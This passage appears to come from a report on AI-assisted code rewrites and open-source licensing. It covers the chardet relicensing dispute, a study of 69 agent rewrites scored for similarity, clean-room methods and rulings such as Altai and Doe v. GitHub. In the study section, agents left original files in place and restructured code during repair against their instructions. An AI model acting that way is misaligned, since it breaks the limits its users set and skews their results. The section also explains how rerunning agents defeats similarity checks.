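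Keeping the chardet name also weakens Blanchard's case. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code needs an independent identity, even if that makes it harder for users to switch. Corbet, too, thinks a new module called "detectchar" would have caused much less controversy.

Blanchard's best argument is that nobody has identified any old code in the new version. In a comment quoted by Willison, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because neither Pilgrim nor, as far as he knew, anyone else had found protected material from earlier versions or offered another workable theory of a violation. In *The Chardet Controversy*, a lawyer's analysis of the case, Meeker considers this probably right. Meeker treats the name as a separate trademark question and suggests that Blanchard may control it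 after maintaining the library for so long.

A ban based on exposure alone would also prevent Blanchard from ever writing another library for the same task because he volunteered to maintain one. Willison mentions a comment calling that absurd. Some overlap might be harmless because authors can generally relicense their own contributions, but a similarity score doesn't show who wrote the matching code. The changelog credits Blanchard with features of version 6 that survive in version 7, such as a setting for the era an encoding dates from.

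The score also covers only the projects compared. The developers of charset-normalizer, a rival library, claim that chardet 7 uses some of their main ideas without acknowledgement, including a way of comparing encodings "with the same algorithm and threshold". This allegation comes from a competitor and concerns ideas more than text, but comparing chardet 7 only with older versions of chardet could not have confirmed or refuted it.

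### Since the release

On 24 March Blanchard changed the licence again, from MIT to 0BSD, which doesn't require attribution, and applied it to all earlier 7.x releases. Meeker reads this as an attempt to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in model-written code. The change doesn't affect Pilgrim's objection, because Blanchard could not release LGPL code under 0BSD either.

Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers. The licence has stood so far, and no court appears to have ruled on it. NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.6.0* shows that development has continued. According to the README in a copy of the chardet repository, the new releases do not derive from the original code and keep the old name to make the transition easier.

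On the legal mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution that redistributes chardet, Beasley and Fontana (2026) discussed what to do about the library. Fontana wrote that Fedora typically doesn't second-guess a project's decision to relicense, although there have been notable exceptions. Licence scanners also don't question the stated licence. They find the 0BSD text in chardet's repository and report 0BSD, without indicating that the original author disputes it.

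In November 2026 Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's recent Macs, changed its licence in the opposite direction, from MIT to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) links the decision to licence laundering with language models. According to the Russian news item *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had published derived work without credit or had used AI tools to rewrite code and hide its origin. The GPL gives Asahi a stronger claim against a company that sells a closed copy, but it doesn't make a disguised rewrite easier to recognise. Omitting the notice from a substantial copy already violated the MIT licence.

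### Sixty-nine rewrites

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) warns that anyone can now deliberately give an assistant a project's GPL source, ask for a reimplementation, revise its style a few times and release the result. Moumoula and colleagues tested how well this works and how the rewritten code scores on similarity to the original. Their agents had the original in the workspace, so a claim of independence would be weaker than under the procedure Blanchard describes.

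The experiment used six popular Python projects, each with fewer than 15,000 lines of code. Five were under the AGPL (a version of the GPL that also covers software offered over a network) and one was under the GPL. A person pasted in a fixed prompt for the rewrite and sent only "Continue" if the agent stopped early. In a new chat, the agent then ran a set of tests and repaired the rewrite until it passed or the attempt ended. Nobody edited the code by hand, and no prompt mentioned evading a licence.

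The tests ran the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and compared the outputs. For a face-swapping program, for example, the rewrite's picture had to be close enough to the original program's result and different enough from the unedited input. Each project had only five or six tests, which executed between 20% and 58% of the original's lines. A pass is therefore good evidence that the main features work, but not that the two programs always behave alike.

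The first 15 rewrites were of the face-swapping program Deep-Live-Cam and compared five agents and three prompts. All 15 passed after repair. The median similarity was 64% when the prompt asked for new names in the same file layout, 51% when it also asked for a different programming style, and 22% when it asked for a new architecture. One rewrite with new names and the old layout scored 99.5%, so JPlag still detects renamed code well. But each agent tried each prompt only once, and one agent's new-architecture rewrite scored the highest of its three because files from the original remained next to the new ones.

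The other 54 rewrites all used the prompt for a new architecture. Three agents each rewrote all six projects three times. The typical rewrite took 30 minutes, plus 20 minutes for repair.

| Project | Median similarity | Range | Below 25% | Passed the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep-Live-Cam | 9.1% | 1.8–29.4% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Algo | 6.8% | 2.2–48.2% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| AgenticSeek | 14.0% | 5.7–28.3% | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
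| ChatTTS | 16.5% | 9.1–36.7% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate | 11.1% | 4.8–19.0% | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Heretic | 26.0% | 5.5–80.4% | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| All | 12.6% | 1.8–80.4% | 42 of 54 | 46 of 54 |

Of the 42 rewrites below 25%, 34 also passed the tests. The 25% threshold is arbitrary, since there is no accepted one for whole projects, but the pattern also holds at 15%, where 26 of the 29 rewrites below the threshold passed.

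### The same agent and prompt, three different scores

Identical instructions often led to very different scores. Claude's three rewrites of Algo, a tool for setting up private networks, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. The researchers measured the total variation in all 54 scores as the sum of their squared distances from the overall average, then divided it among the possible causes. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61%, the project for 14%, the choice of agent for 0.1%, and particular combinations of agent and project for 25%.

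Even 61% may understate the role of chance, because the average of three runs also varies by chance, and some of that variation is counted towards the project or the agent. If neither made any difference, repetition would be expected to account for 36/53 (68%) of the total, given the number of projects, agents and repeats. The measured figure isn't far below that.

For 7 of the 18 combinations of agent and project, the three scores fell on both sides of the 25% threshold. The agents caused some of this by leaving old files in the new project or by restructuring code during repair, which the instructions did not allow. One rewrite of Heretic went from 11.2% to 80.4% during repair. But without the Heretic rewrites, repetition still explained 52% of the variance.

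A person who wants a low score can therefore run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring result. If each run had the study's overall 78% chance of scoring below 25%, three runs would give at least one such score 99% of the time. In the study, the lowest of the three scores for each of the 18 combinations was never above 17.2%.

### Reading high and low scores

A high score is evidence of copying because coincidence rarely produces one. Rewrites of different projects scored at most 10.5% against each other, so a score of 64% would be hard to explain without some connection between the two programs. Shared third-party code could be that connection, so a reviewer still has to look at the matching parts.

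A low JPlag score is consistent with both independent code and a rewrite that changed the structure throughout, because both usually share few long token runs with the original. JPlag isn't designed to find such a rewrite, which is a Type 4 clone of the whole project. The agent had the original for all 54 rewrites, yet 22 of them scored 10.5% or lower, and 10.5% was the highest score for unrelated code.

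A simple calculation shows how little a low score should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader at first considers it equally likely that a program is independent or that an agent wrote it from the original, and that independent programs always score 10.5% or less. About 41% of the rewrites scored that low too. After seeing such a score, the reader should put the probability of independence at

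1 / (1 + 0.41) ≈ 0.71

If the author ran the agent three times and kept the lowest score, the 41% rises to 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. The probability of independence is then 56%, hardly more than before.

The lowest score among the 54 rewrites was 1.8%, above the 1.29% that Blanchard reported, but that doesn't show that chardet 7 is independent. The study covered only six projects, most of them applications that rely heavily on machine-learning libraries. Results could differ for a library like chardet, whose value lies in its own algorithms. The study also had no rewrites made from a specification alone, so we can't tell from it what score Blanchard's procedure would normally produce. Moumoula and colleagues take no position on the dispute.

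### Imports and constants

Even if a rewrite no longer shares runs of tokens with the original, smaller details might still show where it came from. Moumoula and colleagues looked for the external libraries that the original imports. They also looked for a fingerprint of 97 to 172 facts per project, including those imports, distinctive strings, numbers and named settings. A rewrite that imports six of the original's ten libraries retains 60% of them.

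On average, the rewrites retained 54% of the original's imports and 48% of its fingerprint, compared with 10% and 13% for the five unrelated projects. Most rewrites with low JPlag scores also retained clearly more than unrelated code did, so comparing imports and fingerprints looks like a promising way to recognise them.

But much of what a rewrite retains comes from the task. Anyone who writes a face-swapping program in Python will probably use the existing libraries OpenCV, InsightFace and ONNX Runtime, and the same model names. The fingerprint makes this worse because it favours facts that are rare among six projects with different purposes, so it picks out whatever is typical of face swapping. A program for setting up private networks lacks these facts, but any program that doesn't swap faces would lack them too.

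To test whether the similarities came from the task or from the original code, one of the researchers wrote an independent implementation of each project from a description of its functions and the tests. These six controls contained 54% of the originals' imports, the same share as the rewrites. Of a larger set of individual facts, the controls contained 49.7% and the rewrites 44.5%. A random rewrite contained more of these facts than a random control 40% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The rewrites may have contained fewer because the prompt told the agents to rearchitect the project, while the researcher followed the conventions of each field.

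The controls are the weakest part of the study. The same author wrote all of them, one per project, after reading the originals, and may have remembered details from them. Blanchard was in much the same position. The author also extended the controls after seeing the first results, although without consulting the fingerprints. This reversed the result for Deep-Live-Cam, where the rewrites would have retained 8.3 points more than the first control but retained 2.5 points less than the extended one.

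With only six controls, the 40% has a confidence interval of 15% to 67%, so some useful signal could exist. In Algo the rewrites retained 31.5 points more than the control, partly because the control left out the code for setting up remote servers. The gap was still 25.8 points in the one module that both versions covered. A better test would need several controls for each project, written by people who had never seen the original. Because the controls had to score 0% on JPlag, they also can't be used to estimate how high an independent program would normally score.

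### Clean rooms and session records

Traditional clean-room work relies on a record of who saw what. One team studies the original code and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the specification. Willison gives the example of Compaq, whose engineers used this method in 1982 to copy the functions of IBM's BIOS, the basic software that starts a PC. In 1992, the *Altai* court also accepted that a rewrite of this kind did not infringe.

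Reed Smith's *clean room coding in the age of ai* explains that cost used to limit clean-room rewrites. They required two teams, extensive documentation and legal supervision, often for months or years, so following the licence was typically cheaper. An agent removes most of that cost, but if the same agent reads the old code and writes the new code, the two tasks are no longer separate.

The separation now has to be in the workspace. The agent that writes the code should have the specification and the tests but no copy of the original. Starting with an empty repository helps, but it isn't enough if the agent can download the old package. Moumoula and colleagues recommend recording the prompts, the logs and the contents of the workspace, because in their study only the session records showed that the agents had the original, and the similarity scores and retained facts did not.

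Blanchard published much of this material, including transcript evidence for every time Claude touched the old code. Willison learned about `charsets.py` from the published plan, which he could not have done from a similarity score of 1.29%. Critics can use this record to ask precise questions, such as whether the new program contains anything from that file beyond facts about character sets.

The developer of a rewrite normally keeps the session logs and could publish only the cleanest of several sessions. An auditor should ask how many times the agent ran and how the developer chose the published version. A session log also doesn't show what the developer remembered of the original code when writing the design document, or what the model had memorized in training.

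### Clean rooms for language models

Meeker suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between the person who specifies a program and the person who reimplements it. But a model trained on the original isn't neutral in the way that an engineer who never saw it would be. Claude's training data probably contained many copies of chardet, because the library is widely used and its code has been public for twenty years. Those copies make memorisation more likely. Output that looks new can still reproduce what a model learned, as Meeus and colleagues found with single functions.

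Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A strong model with undisclosed training data writes detailed instructions as comments, and a weaker model trained on more carefully chosen data writes the code. He tested this on 105 Python editing problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the comments and each weaker model making 20 attempts per problem. With detailed problem descriptions, these shares of the attempts passed all tests:

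| Model that wrote the code | On its own | With Gemini's comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comma (7 billion parameters) | 9.1% | 21.2% |
| StarCoder2 Instruct (16 billion) | 35.1% | 42.1% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 54.7% | 68.7% |

Gemini on its own passed 57.7% of the time. Comma has the most carefully licensed training data of the three, but even with help it failed nearly four times out of five. Phi-4 did best, but Microsoft hasn't disclosed its training data, so it offers little protection.

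The experiment measured how well the models programmed, not whether their code was independent. Because the task was to edit existing code, the weaker model received that code along with Gemini's comments. A relicensing project would have to withhold the original from the model and check that the instructions didn't describe it line by line, since detailed enough comments could reveal its structure. Hanmongkolchai doesn't claim that the resulting code would be legally distinct.

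He also knew of no usable model trained only on public-domain text. Comma's training data is permissively licensed, but most of it still requires attribution.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) formalises the problem of training exposure by comparing the real model with a hypothetical one trained without the protected work. Let β be the probability that a user of the hypothetical model would produce something substantially similar to that work. Clean-room protection requires the probability of copying with the real model to stay below a limit κ, which depends on β. β would be high for a user who pastes the original into the prompt, because even a model that had never seen the work could then copy it, and should be low for a user who only asks for a character-encoding detector.

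The definition separates what the user supplied from what the model memorised, but measuring the two probabilities for chardet would be very difficult. It would require a second version of Claude trained without any release of chardet, including copies in other projects. Each version would then have to rewrite the library many times, and someone would have to decide which rewrites were substantially similar to the original.

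## How close a copy must be to infringe (1992–2026)

"Substantially similar" is a legal standard, and no score from JPlag or BLEU corresponds to it. A court first asks whether the defendant copied at all, because an independent implementation doesn't infringe, however closely it resembles the original. It then asks whether the defendant took enough of what copyright protects. Besides literal copying of lines of code, non-literal copying, which reproduces a program's structure or organisation in new lines, can also infringe.

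A reproduction that a detector misses is therefore a compliance failure only if it contains protected material. An open-source licence permits acts that copyright would otherwise forbid, so a developer who takes nothing protected doesn't need the permission. Version 3 of the GPL, which TechnoLlama quotes, includes this limit in its definition of modifying a work, which is copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission".

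Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. For example, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), copyright covers *The Lion King*, but nobody owns the idea of lions loosely acting out *Hamlet*. Ideas and expression are harder to separate in a program, because most of what a programmer writes is there to make the program work.

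### Computer Associates v. Altai

The best-known American method for separating a program's protected expression from its unprotected ideas comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests so that it could run under different operating systems. A programmer who moved to Altai took ADAPTER's source code with him and used it to write about 30% of a similar component called OSCAR. Altai's managers learned of this from the lawsuit. They then had eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR rewrite it without access to the old code.

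Altai accepted liability for the first version and had to pay $364,444. The appeal concerned the rewrite, which had almost no lines in common with ADAPTER. Computer Associates argued that the structure was still too similar. To decide this, the judges set out three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The court breaks the original down into levels, from the individual instructions up to the program's overall purpose.
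2. **Filtration.** At each level it removes what copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, anything that efficiency dictates, anything that outside factors dictate (such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs or standard programming practice), and anything in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** It compares what remains with the defendant's program, and considers how important the copied parts are to the original as a whole.

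The rewrite did not infringe, because little of ADAPTER remained after the second step. Most of the similar parameter lists and macros (named blocks of instructions) were in the public domain or followed from what the program had to do. The operating system determined the list of services that both programs requested, and the overall organisation was too obvious to protect.

Other American courts have adopted or adapted this test. English judges have criticised it, according to TechnoLlama, and instead work directly from the distinction between idea and expression.

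### The test applied to thin_events

Suppose the owner of `thin_events` sued over two of its copies, the renamed `space_readings` (in its Type 2 version) and the restructured `spaced`. A court that followed *Altai* might sort the function's elements like this:

| Element of `thin_events` | Result of filtration | In `space_readings`? | In `spaced`? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping events at least a minimum time apart | Out: an idea | Yes | Yes |
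| Sorting, then keeping each event that is late enough | Out: a method, and an efficient one | Yes | Yes |
| `sorted`, an empty list, `append` and a loop | Out: standard Python practice | Yes | Mostly |
| The names `kept`, `last` and `gap` | Might stay, but short and descriptive | No | No |
| The comment | Might stay, but it only describes the rule | No | No |
| The default of 30 | Might stay if arbitrary | No | Yes |

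The only possible expression that `spaced` keeps from the original is the number 30, and a court would be very unlikely to protect a single number. A detector that misses `spaced` therefore probably misses nothing of legal importance. Even `space_readings`, which copies the original line for line, keeps only elements that the court would probably have filtered out.

Copying even a short function can infringe, and lawyers evidently can't give developers a safe number of lines. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed by copying `rangeCheck`, a nine-line Java function (the same length as `thin_events`). Google argued that so few lines out of thousands were too trivial to matter, but an appeals court upheld the finding in 2014. The two companies had agreed on damages of zero. In 2021, a lawyer writing on TechnoLlama thought that even the 20 or so lines of the Quake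 routine were probably too few to infringe.

Restructured code is more likely to infringe when the original is larger and its author had more choices to make. Suppose the same GPL project contains a 2,000-line module that sorts faulty sensor readings into 14 categories the author invented, tests for them in an unusual order and divides the work among 30 functions. An agent rewrites every line but keeps the categories, the order and the division. If no technical requirement dictated those choices, some of them could survive filtration. JPlag might still give the rewrite a very low similarity score.

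A court would also look at all the copied material together. If an assistant reproduced several methods from one class, a few lines at a time, the owner of the class could sue over the total.

The commission function that Meeus and colleagues found is a harder case. The 4.5% rate for Varna isn't technically required, so the numbers might survive filtration. But they are also a company's business rules, which a court could treat as part of an unprotected method.

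Filtration can remove an entire original if a model wrote it. According to Legal 500's *Your Team Uses AI To Write Code* (2026), prompting a model, then reviewing and accepting its output, generally isn't enough for American copyright. The FSFE says nobody can apply a licence, including a copyleft one, to software that copyright doesn't cover. As models write more public code, an index will therefore contain more files that have licence notices but no copyright to license, and scanners will still report those licences.

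### Doe v. GitHub and the missing notices

The programmers who sued over Copilot in 2022 based their main claim on the notices that Copilot leaves out, and did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as the author's name, a copyright notice or the licence terms. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* suggests a financial reason for this choice. The DMCA allows damages of up to $25,000 per violation, while damages for ordinary infringement are capped at $30,000 per work, however many copies there are.

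Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in northern California dismissed most of the other claims in May 2023. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists among them fraud, interference with contracts, and a claim under Section 1202(a), the DMCA's rule against false copyright information. Section 1202(a) would be the obvious rule to apply when an assistant adds the wrong author and licence to code, as Copilot did with the Quake routine.

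Tigar later also dismissed the claim over missing notices, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) describes this as a requirement that the work without the notice be identical to the original. The plaintiffs had alleged that Copilot produced modified copies even more often than verbatim ones, which is plausible but defeated their claim under this rule. On 27 September 2024 Tigar allowed an immediate appeal on whether the law requires identical copies. Several publishers' groups supported the plaintiffs, and one, STM, argued that the requirement conflicted with the wording and purpose of the law.

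Both sides used evidence about how often Copilot copies. The complaint quoted GitHub's estimate that about 1% of suggestions might match the training data, well above the share in GitHub's own recitation study. An amended version also pointed out that the matching filter is optional, so a user can leave it off and receive the matching code, but this did not persuade Tigar.

The appeals court gave such evidence more weight, but only on the preliminary question of standing, which is whether the plaintiffs faced a real enough risk of injury to sue. The research on memorisation and the existence of GitHub's filter helped make that risk plausible, as Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) explains, but they did not establish that anyone had removed a notice.

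On 16 September 2026 the court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, wrote that Copilot and Codex don't remove notices from existing copies but "create new works that never contained that information". The judges rejected the requirement that copies be identical, which the defendants no longer defended in its literal form. National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* reports that the court called "identicality" a misnomer. Someone who reproduces a whole work without its notice can't avoid liability by making a few cosmetic changes.

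The decision depended on whether there had been a copy with a notice on it. National Law Review's *AI Learning or AI Copying* recounts the court's example of a person who reprints a photograph but removes the photographer's printed credit by cropping it out. According to the complaint, however, Copilot predicts likely code from statistical patterns, and the court treated the result as a new work even where it matches training code. A search engine that displayed a stored file without its notice might be different.

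The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the lawsuit an attempt to stretch a narrow provision. But the judges were ruling on the plaintiffs' description of Copilot, before any trial of the facts. A model that writes out a memorised function token by token doesn't look anything up, but the user may receive the same text that a search engine would return. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of DMCA CMI Removal Claim* notes that other facts could lead to another result. The result might differ, for example, if a coding agent opens a GPL file and copies a function into the user's project without the file's header, because the agent is working from an existing copy with a notice.

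The court did not consider whether GitHub and OpenAI had removed notices while preparing the training data, because the plaintiffs had given up that argument in the district court. It also declined to decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. Two claims for breach of contract, based on the programmers' terms for using their code, survived the earlier dismissals and remain before the district court.

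The ruling changes little for developers. Code copied from an MIT-licensed function must still carry the licence notice if the copied part is substantial, even if Copilot never "removed" one.

### European rulings on memorised text

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that storing them there was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the parameters are only numbers. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. European law lets people copy works to analyse them, but in the court's view this exception didn't cover memorised works. The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible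 for the output.

If the parameters contain a copy, there is much less difference between generating a text and retrieving it. The Munich decision doesn't directly contradict *Doe v. GitHub*, because the judges applied a different law to a different question, but the two courts started from opposing views of the same kind of system.

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator. It held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its parameters didn't store them. That case involved nothing comparable to the nine songs, and Getty had dropped its claims about training and output during the trial. Both decisions came from courts of first instance.

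The Munich court's reasoning about parameters could apply to code, since EU law also gives the owner of a program control over copies in any form. The result would depend more on the particular code, because song lyrics consist almost entirely of free choices, while a function like `thin_events` involves few. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice also held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does. The German decision is therefore most relevant to long, distinctive code that a model reproduces verbatim or nearly so, and much less relevant to functional memorisation, where only the behaviour matches.

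It also would not protect a company that ships the code. OpenAI may be responsible for what ChatGPT displays, but the company shipping the code makes and distributes its own copies.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also commit to forbidding infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warning users against them in the documentation. Both commitments apply whether the company builds the model into its own product or supplies it to someone else.

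The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. It sets no match length, minimum recall or test. A filter that blocks output with 150 matching characters is the kind of safeguard it describes, but that filter would block boilerplate that nobody owns and let through a long copied function with renamed variables, which could still infringe.

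### Do the missed copies matter?

Text matchers arguably miss little of legal importance, because copyright excludes ideas, processes and methods of operation. A paraphrase that keeps only these elements does not breach a licence. This applies to some of the functional memorisation that Meeus and colleagues found. Anyone may write a function that recognises a credit card's brand from its first digits, or one that limits requests with a leaky-bucket algorithm. A checker that flagged every such function would in effect extend the GPL to methods that the code's authors never owned.

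The opposing argument is that copyright has always protected more than the literal text. A novelist can't copy another's detailed plot and change every sentence, and the court in *Altai* accepted that a program's structure can have similar protection. The Free Software Foundation's position that a translated program stays under the GPL depends on the same principle. On this view, an agent that rewrites a project file by file can produce an infringing version that no token matcher would flag.

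Both arguments are sound, but they suit different cases. For a single short function, filtration usually leaves so little protected expression that a missed Type 4 clone is unlikely to matter. A module or a whole project involves many more free choices, so a low similarity score there is poor evidence of compliance. Near-verbatim copies of longer functions are a concern under both arguments, because renaming doesn't remove the author's selection and arrangement of the code. Strict text filters also miss these copies.

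When a tool finds a match, Legal 500 recommends treating it as something to review, "not an automatic infringement finding". The reviewer then records whether the company will follow the licence, ask for permission, replace the code or delay the release.

### Questions without a ruling

No court appears to have decided whether a generated function infringes the copyright in the code it reproduces, or how to apply *Altai*'s filtration to code that a model has restructured. A court would also have to decide what counts as copying when the developer has never seen the original. An owner normally supports a claim of copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work, but here the work was in the model's training data and the developer may not have known it existed. Ignorance alone would not be a defence, because American law doesn't require intent for infringement, but it does require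 that someone copied the work.

The chardet rewrite raises the same question about a maintainer who knew the old code well, but nobody has taken that dispute to court. The contract claims in *Doe v. GitHub* may produce the first ruling on whether an assistant's output can breach an open-source licence. But the defendants are the companies that built and sold the assistant, so even a clear ruling might not settle what obligations a developer has after accepting and shipping a suggestion.
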